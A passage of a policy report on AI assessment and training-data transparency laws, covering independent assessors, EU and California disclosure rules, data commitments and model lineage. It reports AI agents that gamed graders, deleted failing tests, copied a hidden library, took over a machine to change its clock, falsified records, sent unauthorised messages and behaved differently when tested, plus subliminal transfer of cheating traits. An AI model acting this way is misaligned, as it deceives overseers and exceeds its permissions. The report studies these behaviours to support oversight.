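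Assessors will also compete for very few clients, since only very large developers would have to hire an IVO. Suppose an IVO earns $4 million a year from one developer. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points, it costs the IVO $1 million a year in expected income. The bill forbids developers to make a compliance auditor's pay depend on the results, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but only if the regulator notices leniency before an accident reveals it.

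Pooled funding would deal with this more directly. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, and a similar levy could pay assessors whom the regulator assigns. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* offers another model, Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because a strong rating is valuable to them. Every car faces the same tests, so a manufacturer gains nothing by looking for a lenient tester. This model would work well for standard measurements, such as how often an agent obeys hidden instructions, but less well for threat modelling, where the assessor has to look for what is specific to one company's systems.

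### Release dates

METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in 2025 (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*). METR thought more effort would probably have produced higher scores. A rushed test therefore tends to make a model look less capable, and safer, than it is. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Embedded assessors can avoid some of this by starting during training, so that release day isn't their only deadline. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports would also continue regardless of the release schedule. But the bill would not require a favourable report before a developer releases a model. The deadlines for recommendations and responses add up to three weeks, so a model could reach millions of users while its safeguards were still in dispute.

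Time was short even in the OpenAI investigation, though no product release depended on it. Wijk and colleagues ran 12 automated searches across the transcripts but had little time to use the results of three of them.

### Liability

An assessor that approves a model before a catastrophe could face claims far larger than its assets. Few nonprofits could survive such a lawsuit, and insurers might refuse to cover them. The FRONTIER Act therefore protects licensed IVOs from nearly all claims over catastrophic harm. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property in such a disaster could not sue the IVO, however careless it had been.

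That may be necessary to have any assessors at all, but it removes one of the usual reasons to be careful. An IVO can still lose its licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if models the IVO verified fail to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An IVO could therefore protect itself by recommending a remedy for everything. But a report with 200 recommendations would be nearly useless to the developer, who needs to know that the mirror comes first. Regulators could discourage this by requiring assessors to rank their findings and judging them on the ranking.

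### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research and OpenAI found in joint work that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. Independent assessors face the same problem, and a model may even recognise an outside organisation's unfamiliar tests more easily than the developer's own.

Deeper access helps because assessors can study what agents did during real, unstaged work and training. The transcripts from OpenAI were useful evidence partly for this reason. Although they came from a test, the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. The agents also falsified records, so even real transcripts need a copy that the agent cannot reach.

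The assessor can also rely less on the agent's behaviour. For the invoicing job, a consultant can read the permissions on the cloud key and test the mirror's internet connection with the agent switched off, so neither result depends on whether the agent detects that it is being watched.

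## Training-data records and the laws that require them

An assessor can also read a training-data record without running the agent. A good record shows what the agent could have learned, including things that never come up in a test. But legislators wrote most training-data laws for other readers, mainly copyright holders, and those laws require much less than an assessor would need.

### What a full record would hold

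A full record would give each dataset's source, its collection date and the developer's rights to use it. It would list the filters that removed material and the transformations, such as translation, that changed the rest. It would also give the dataset's mixture weight (its share of the training), its place in the order of training and the models trained on it.

Mixture weights matter because a model may read one dataset many times and barely sample another. The number of passes through a dataset is

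$$\text{passes}=\frac{wD}{n}$$

where $w$ is the weight, $D$ is the number of tokens in the whole run and $n$ is the number in the dataset. In a run of 33 trillion tokens, a model would read a 30-billion-token collection of hacking tutorials 11 times if its weight were 1%. At a weight of 0.01%, it would see about a ninth of the collection once. Two developers could therefore publish identical lists of sources after training very different models.

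A record for one dataset behind the software-engineering agent might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Database-migration exercises, version 3 |
| Source | 40,000 public code projects, with tests written by an earlier model, Coder-3 |
| Date | Collected January to March 2026 |
| Rights | Open-source licences; 312 projects without a licence removed |
| Filters | Duplicates, passwords and personal data removed |
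| Transformations | Each project turned into an exercise with an old database, a new one and a set of tests |
| Mixture weight | 4% of the reinforcement-learning stage |
| Order of use | After general coding exercises, before long tasks |
| Scoring rule | Full marks if no test fails |
| Resulting models | Coder-4, and Coder-4 Mini through Coder-4's answers |
| Commitment | Hash published on 2 April 2026 |

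The scoring rule may be the most useful entry in an agent's record, although it isn't a fact about the data in the usual sense, because an agent could get full marks on these exercises by deleting every test that failed.

Linked records form a lineage graph. Each dataset, processing step and model version is a point on the graph, and an arrow runs from each input to whatever the developer made with it. If engineers discover that Coder-3 wrote faulty tests, they can follow the arrows forward to the exercises, then to Coder-4 and Coder-4 Mini. Someone starting from Coder-4 Mini can follow the arrows backward to the 40,000 projects, even though that model never trained on them directly. Either search fails if an arrow is missing, and developers often don't know where their data came from.

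### Committing to a dataset without revealing it

After an accident, a developer might be tempted to alter its records. A hash published earlier, which is a fingerprint like those KNOX takes of software, would expose the change, because constructing a second file with the same hash is impractical. If the developer publishes a dataset's hash in April and a regulator demands the dataset in October, the regulator can hash the file it receives and check whether the two hashes match.

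The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents unless somebody can guess them. A rival who suspects that the company used a particular public dataset could hash that dataset and look for a match. To prevent this, the company adds a secret random number $r$ to the dataset $x$ before applying the hash function $H$:

$$c=H(r\,\|\,x)$$

The company publishes $c$ and reveals $r$ and $x$ only to someone entitled to check them. Cryptographers call $c$ a commitment because the company can no longer swap the dataset for another without being caught.

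With a single hash of the whole dataset, the company would have to hand over all the data to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each document together with a random number unique to that document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. It can then prove that a document is in a set of a billion by revealing only the document, its random number and about 30 other hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. Proving that a document was absent is harder, partly because a copy with one altered comma has an entirely different hash. The published hash also doesn't prove that the company trained on the dataset it hashed, which requires a separate check.

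### Documentation formats

The best-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. Because a datasheet describes a dataset on its own, it normally omits the dataset's weight in the training mixture, the order in which the data was used, and the models trained on it.

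Model cards describe a finished model's intended uses and test results but usually provide little detail about its training data. The card for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, lists broad categories such as licensed data and data from crawlers.

An AI bill of materials is similar to a lineage graph. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, to include models and datasets. The two main standards for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets, as well as for hashes and licences. A program can search lists in these formats to find every product that uses a faulty dataset. But the lists don't normally include the proportions of each dataset used or the training schedule, and a supplier can leave out whatever it doesn't know or would rather not disclose.

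### Three levels of disclosure

People use "training-data transparency" for three different duties. A public summary describes roughly what kinds of data went into a model. A confidential record gives regulators more detail, perhaps including how the data was filtered and the proportions of each kind. Item-level traceability would let someone check whether a particular novel, medical file or code project was in the training data.

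A novelist could learn from a public summary that a developer used fiction as training data. An official with the confidential record might find which collection of books the fiction came from, but only item-level tracing would show whether the novelist's own book was in it. People can easily mistake a law that requires one level of detail for a law that requires the next, especially when its supporters promise that creators will find out whether companies used their work.

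### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, a developer that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the required template. The summary must cover every stage of training and has three parts: general information, data sources, and the handling of copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

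The form is deliberately coarse. Developers report the amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens falls into the same range as one trained on 330 trillion. A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, so no developer has to name more than 33 public text datasets. A developer with 20 trillion tokens of public text could leave a 500-billion-token dataset unnamed.

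A developer that scraped websites itself must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer must disclose only that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images or other media. It can describe other private datasets in general terms unless their use is already public. It must name any model on the market that generated synthetic training data, but does not have to reveal the exact mix of sources.

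The European Commission decided that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the AI Act requires. It recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a given work was in the data. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the rule took effect, and can leave justified gaps where the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

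### The EU's confidential documentation

Developers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to cover the type and provenance of the training data, the number of data points, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and the methods used to detect unsuitable sources and bias. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission has been able to demand documents since 2 August 2026.

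An assessor could start to learn something at this level of detail. But a developer could meet the "type and provenance" requirement with one paragraph per source, and the annex doesn't mention the order in which the model was trained on the data.

The Act has separate data rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must examine the origin, preparation and possible biases of their data, which must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) summarises the aim as minimising risks and discriminatory outcomes. Authorities can access the training datasets themselves where necessary for their work, so this part of the Act could allow them to check individual items.

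These rules are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The invoicing agent would probably never be covered, because the high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is used for, and moving a database isn't one of the listed uses.

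### California and China

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI offered to the public in the state since January 2022, whether free or paid. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current text. Developers must post a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, any copyrighted or personal content, when the data was collected and first used, and the purpose of any cleaning. They must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, but need not name the model that generated it.

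AB 2013 has no size threshold, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law covers fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance. The five-person start-up that tuned an open-weight model for database work would therefore have to publish a training-data summary if it sold its agent openly in California, although most of the frontier laws would not apply to it. AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity. An agent built only to defend networks might qualify, even though an assessor would want to know how much it had learned about attacking them.

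China relies on confidential disclosure. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal data. During an inspection, a provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data and the rules for labelling it. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, not systems that a company only develops or uses internally.

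In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that turns these duties into records and tests. It later became the basis for a national standard. Providers need licences for open-source data, collection records for data they gathered themselves and contracts for data they bought. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content, a category that includes political material. A sample of 4,000 can therefore contain up to 160 bad items and still pass. The test works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one item in 100,000 were dangerous, a sample of 4,000 would include no dangerous items about 96% of the time.

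| Rule | Public summary | Confidential record | Individual items |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary for general-purpose models | Yes | No | No, apart from voluntary answers about websites |
| EU technical documentation | No | Yes, on request | No |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | No | Yes, from December 2027 | Possibly, because authorities can inspect datasets |
| California's AB 2013 | Yes | No | No |
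| China's generative AI rules | No | Yes, during inspections | Partly, through contracts and collection records |

### Compliance so far

Developers were slow to publish the training-data summaries that EU law requires. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models since the requirement took effect, with little more than a paragraph on training data for each. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reported that an exhaustive search found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026) reported that an AI Office official complained in March that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the summary. The AI Office couldn't impose fines until August, so these companies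 risked little by waiting.

The deadline led more developers to publish summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries by 7 August. Most got a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the form requires it. Many named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages the model was trained on. The group found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

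AIAL also found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may not have needed a separate summary if it built Sol from Luna without changing much. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, and a lineage record should contain that kind of information.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information that month. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, sent a large batch about copyright. Soares quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who considers the requests to developers without summaries a necessary first step but doubts that requests alone will enforce the Act.

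Companies' disclosures under California's law have been equally general. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified a specific dataset, and Goodwin expects other developers to do the same. The law has no penalty of its own, though Popular AI notes that the state could probably enforce it under its unfair competition law.

### The challenge to AB 2013

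Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company claims that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, takes the company's property by destroying trade secrets, and is unconstitutionally vague.

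California replies that the law requires only factual descriptions of a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for the company. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he objected to xAI's reliance on generalisations and hypotheticals. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

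If the appeals court applied strict scrutiny, California would have to show that its training-data rule served a compelling interest and was closely tailored to it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that such a ruling, if broad, could also threaten the frontier transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win but worries that repeated requests for injunctions could make such laws unpredictable.

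Congress could override AB 2013 before the court rules. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would override state laws on model development for three years but leave copyright and privacy laws in place. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names AB 2013 as one of the laws that would be overridden and objects that it burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier labs. The office says a federal standards agency would also develop a template for documenting models, with entries such as the training-data cutoff date and supported languages. That would be a poor replacement for AB 2013, because a cutoff date doesn't show where the data came from. AB 2013 might survive under Trahan's more recent outline for the FRONTIER Act, which would preserve state laws that are more protective.

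### Trade secrets

xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. Open Future thinks complete summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because the major developers all pre-train on essentially the same public web. Both could be right about different parts of the data. A list of large websites probably gives away little. A set of 10,000 exercises that taught an agent to work for four days without supervision could be worth a great deal, and a rival might copy the idea from a good description.

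The Commission's template already requires less detail about private sources than about public ones. A regulator could go further by having developers publish the sources of scraped data and file the exercises, scoring rules and mixture weights confidentially. Each developer would also publish a hash of its confidential filing, so that the regulator could detect later changes. Confidential filing wouldn't satisfy a company that distrusts the regulator's security, because a database of every frontier developer's training methods would be a valuable target for spies. Inspectors could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive records on the developer's premises.

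### Personal data that must be deleted

EU data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Suppose a customer finds that her address appeared in a public code project and is now in the exercises. The developer may have to delete it, but a traceability rule would require an unaltered record of what the model trained on. Even a hash of the address can be personal data if someone could discover the address by hashing likely ones until one matched.

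Because each document in the Merkle tree is hashed with a random number, the developer can delete both the document and its number but keep the hash. The tree stays intact, and nobody can test guesses about the document's contents against the hash. The register would record when and why the document was deleted. A dishonest developer could use the same procedure to destroy embarrassing evidence, so someone outside the company should approve deletions while an investigation is open.

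Legislators could also rely on an existing exception that lets companies keep personal data when EU or member-state law requires it. A traceability statute could require companies to keep the data for a fixed period, under restricted access, though an American statute wouldn't trigger the exception. Deleting the address from the dataset also doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it, but the lineage graph would at least identify which models had trained on it.

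### Copyright and the reward for silence

A precise training-data record can lead to expensive lawsuits against the company that keeps it. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that rightsholders still have to prove that a developer used their work, and warns that public summaries could expose developers to legal claims. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of about 500,000 books. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover would face a maximum fine of $300 million for an inadequate EU summary. If a good summary seemed likely to prompt a similar lawsuit, the developer would risk far less money by accepting the fine.

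Lawsuits can reveal which individual works were used in training, but slowly. In one case against it, Meta said it had trained on only nine issues of magazines, published over 17 years. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge thought this unlikely. The plaintiffs were already in court by then, and a photographer with one stolen picture could rarely afford to get that far.

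One possible solution is to bar the use of confidential safety records in copyright cases. Developers would have less reason to keep poor records, but rightsholders would understandably object that the state was hiding evidence they need. Another option, which members of the European Parliament have debated, is to presume that a developer used a work if it hasn't met its transparency duties. This would make it riskier for developers to disclose nothing and let them use a complete record as a defence, but they might face many weak claims from people whose work they never used. The bar is probably the better option for a safety regulator, which needs candid records soon and has no stake in who gets paid.

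### Whether these rules serve safety

The existing rules help a little. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers supporting California argued that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions or their answers during training. Its score may then reflect memory instead of skill. An agent that has read descriptions of containment tests might also recognise such a test more easily. But a public summary that omits small datasets will usually omit the test questions too, since they take up almost no space.

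The mismatch is greater for high-autonomy AI. Copyright holders care about who wrote a text, and fairness rules address whom the data represents, but an assessor of the software-engineering agent wants to know what its training rewarded. Even if the code projects behind the migration exercises were all properly licensed, contained no personal data and had a good balance of languages, the scoring rule would still teach the agent to delete tests. The EU template has no field for scoring rules, and AB 2013 doesn't list them among its 12 topics.

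The EU summary is due only when a model reaches the market, and AB 2013 applies only when a system becomes available to the public. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack met neither condition, so neither rule required OpenAI to publish a summary for it. The Commission's view that duties begin with pre-training is disputed, but it could at least make the technical documentation due earlier.

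A traceability rule meant for safety would apply from the training run onward and cover models used only inside the company. It would require a confidential record of the training text, exercises, tools, scoring rules and known cases of cheating. Most of this already exists in some form, because engineers need it to repeat or repair a run. OpenAI used such records to find that training had rewarded complex cheating. Keeping every agent's transcript would take a lot of storage, so a regulator might accept samples from ordinary runs and complete transcripts from runs that set off an alert.

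## Why the origins of training data are hard to record

A developer can record only what it knows about its data, and websites, dataset publishers and other model developers all pass on text without much of its history. Training data for agents is also hard to trace because agents learn much of their behaviour from practice tasks rather than from collected text.

### Collecting text from the web

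If an average web page has 1,000 tokens, a training run of 33 trillion tokens is equivalent to 33 billion pages. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, paid people $25 an hour to document AI models. At that wage, spending one minute on each page would cost nearly $14 billion, so programs have to do most of the recording. A program can easily save a page's address and the date, but it has trouble telling who wrote the text.

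An address is weak evidence of a text's origin because the same text often appears in many places. The 40,000 public code projects behind the migration exercises probably contain many functions that programmers copied from elsewhere. If a programmer copied a function from a project with a strict licence into one with a looser licence, the developer's program would record the looser licence for the copy. If the program then removed duplicates and deleted the original, it would also delete the only link to the true source. It could instead keep a list of every address where the text appeared. This would mainly require more storage, since the program already has to find the copies to remove them.

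Permission to use a page can change too. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) reports an audit of 14,000 web domains that supplied AI datasets. In the year to 2024, websites fully closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and at least 28% of its best-maintained and most important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Some sites' terms of service also didn't match their robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to crawlers. A record that use was permitted is therefore of little use without a date and a copy of both documents.

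A developer could save every page along with its permissions. At about four bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens take up roughly 130 terabytes, which would cost around $2,600 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. The legal cost could be far higher. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the lawsuit over pirated books that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, the court held that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. A developer that keeps everything for traceability may therefore be keeping copies that expose it to lawsuits. It could delete the pages and keep their hashes, but a hash doesn't reveal what a page contained if the page has since disappeared.

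### Missing and mistaken licences

Packaged datasets ought to be easier to trace, because the publisher can attach a licence. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal experts, checked 44 popular collections containing 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models. Annotators gathered every licence statement they could find, looked for one that the creators had applied to the data and not just to the accompanying code, and sorted the licences by what they allowed (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*).

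In a review of fewer than 2,000 datasets, more than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Where Hugging Face did show a licence, it fell into a different category from the one the dataset's creators had chosen in 66% of cases, and was often more permissive. Annotators cut the unspecified share to 30%, so much of the missing information could be found, but finding it took a lot of expert work even for so few datasets.

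Two audits in 2026 followed licences from datasets to models and on to applications. One of them, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models labelled with a permissive licence. When a dataset had proper notices, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept them. Just under 6% of applications kept the notices of the models they used.

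*Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains, and 62.3% passed through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. Permissive licences survived to the end of the chain in 95.1% of cases. Every kind of licence that imposed real obligations, such as sharing derived work on the same terms, survived in fewer than 7% of cases.

Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training data, and both audits could cover only those models. Even then, researchers in the earlier audit could not identify the datasets behind nearly a fifth of the names.

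Losing a licence label is mainly a copyright problem, but it suggests that safety records may be lost too. A label of only a word or two is often lost over two handovers, so a page about filters and scoring rules is unlikely to be preserved more reliably.

Jewitt and colleagues want publishers to fill in the field that Hugging Face already provides for training datasets, which would take minutes for anyone who knows which datasets were used. Repairing old entries may take less work than it sounds, because the most-used tenth of the unlicensed datasets, a few hundred at most, accounts for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a definite licence that its data never had. Researchers could investigate those datasets by hand, although the correct entry for some, such as a scrape of thousands of websites, will still be "unknown".

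### Text written by other models

Synthetic data is training material written by a model. Developers often use it for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The fictional Coder-4 Mini learned from Coder-4 this way. Distillation is usually a cheap way to make a small model good at something.

Synthetic text complicates the record because the model that wrote it has its own origins. If Coder-3 wrote the tests for an exercise, the exercise's origins include everything that shaped Coder-3. Web pages make this harder because a page may give no sign that a model wrote it.

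Experiments on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggest that an inspector can't avoid tracing this history just by reading the synthetic data. In 2026, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that broke the number format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They fine-tuned a control student on numbers that the same model had written without the instruction about the animal.

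The researchers then asked both students to name a favourite animal. For many animals, the student named its teacher's favourite more often than the control did, although it had received only numbers from the teacher. The effect was stronger for politicians. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for its control. The numbers showed almost no sign of the teacher's preference. A simple classifier that tried to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

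More worrying traits can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it could win only by hacking. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the unaltered model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

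### Why the starting model matters

The original experiments found that a preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A short calculation suggests why. Let the student start with parameters $\theta$, and let the teacher have $\theta+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that gave it the trait. On a prompt $x$, the teacher's output scores differ from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ describes how the scores respond to each parameter. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by

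$$\Delta=\eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J(x)\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The product is never negative, so the step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. With a different base model, the two sets of parameters don't correspond and the argument fails.

This calculation covers one small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will appear. In the experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, student models whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers sometimes named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral showed almost no effect.

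Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The researchers found that the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in about half its answers when its instructions matched those from training, but in 20% or fewer when they didn't.

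If they are right, the five-person start-up that adapts a model on a small budget faces a greater risk than a frontier developer that retrains all the parameters. *Beyond Owls* doesn't settle this, because its student models were also trained with LoRA. In its chess experiment, moreover, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text.

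Ignoring data from an unrelated model would still be unwise. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate form of the attack that works whichever model produced the data and survived 11 defences applied to the data.

The record should therefore name the model that wrote each batch, its exact version, its base model and the instructions it was following. In the animal experiment, the same model wrote both sets of numbers and only a few sentences in the prompt differed, so a label such as "Written by Coder-3" would not distinguish them. The record should also state whether the student learned from text or from probabilities.

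All this adds only a few lines per batch when a developer runs its own teacher model. A developer that buys its data may be unable to get the information, because the seller might not know it or might consider it a secret. Researchers are working on ways to find hidden signals in the data, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes one that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance. Until such methods prove reliable, testing the teacher is probably more worthwhile, because a model's tendency to cheat is easier to spot in its behaviour than in the random numbers it generates. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on models it uses only as teachers and to filter synthetic data more strictly.

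### Tasks, graders and rewards

Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI models increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. For agents, one of the most important is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task in a practice environment, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the software-engineering agent learned to delete failing tests this way, it learned from its own attempt that earned full marks, and no document in its training data need have mentioned the trick.

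OpenAI found cases like this in the training of the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the hidden original and copied it. Another had to give a post a particular timestamp, which the website didn't allow, so the agent took control of the machine it was using and changed the time. Both agents were rewarded. As the cheating increased over the training runs, so did attempts to probe the environment for unintended tools.

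During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. A record of monthly totals alone would not have shown that change. OpenAI discovered these patterns afterwards by reviewing the written reasoning and actions from millions of stored attempts.

A list of tasks would not have been enough either, because a task's description can differ from what the agent actually faces. OpenAI says that, at this scale, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to rule out impossible tasks like the one whose documents its sandbox blocked. For the migration exercises, a useful record would have to keep:

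| What to keep | For the migration exercises | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Task and starting state | The code, both databases, the tools and the network settings | Whether an honest solution was possible |
| Grader | Every version of the scoring program, with dates | Whether deleting a test earned full marks |
| Rewards | The score of each attempt and when training used it | Which behaviour the training strengthened |
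| Sample runs | The agent's reasoning, commands and results | How the agent earned its score |

Reviewing records can cost more than storing them. Suppose a developer runs 10 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. The text takes up about 4 terabytes and costs about $80 a month to store. Saving a one-gigabyte copy of the machine after every attempt would cost about $200,000 a month. Having a model read all the text at $1 per million tokens would cost $1 million, not counting the cost of having people check its findings.

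Recording only a sample of attempts saves money but can miss rare behaviour. If a new kind of cheating occurred in 50 attempts, a random 1% sample would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them. The developer could also keep every attempt that scored full marks on a task nearly all the others had failed, since a sudden success may mean that the agent has found a shortcut. Some of these successes will be legitimate. OpenAI points out that a developer may want the agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes cheating hard to define during training. Keeping the whole transcript, not just a "cheating" label, lets someone else judge the attempt later.

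### Models built from other models

The records become harder to connect when several firms build on one another's work. Suppose the start-up's database agent has this history:

1. A large developer publishes an open-weight base model without listing its training data.
2. A consultancy fine-tunes the model on exercises and answers from Coder-3.
3. A hobbyist merges the consultancy's version with another version of the same base model, by averaging their parameters.
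4. The start-up downloads the merged model and fine-tunes it on its own database exercises.

When the agent deletes a failing test in the invoicing program, the start-up checks its exercises and finds nothing wrong. The habit came from Coder-3, which nobody at the start-up has heard of. The start-up has complete records of only the last step.

Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and the field that names a model's parent is optional and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models document no parent. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Over the same years, a new layer of firms and hobbyists emerged between the original developers and users, adapting and repackaging models.

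A parent model's documentation is also an unreliable description of the models derived from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared the descriptions of 1.86 million models and found that two models with the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent.

For open-weight models, the parameters can supply part of the missing history. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads small samples from fixed positions in a model and compares them with samples from known base models. It named the right parent in all 13 test cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong models. It can also analyse merges. If the hobbyist's parameters are

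$$W=0.6\,W_A+0.4\,W_B$$

then every sample from the merged model is the same 60:40 mixture, and the tool can solve for the proportions. In one real merge, its answers were within 0.011 of the published figures.

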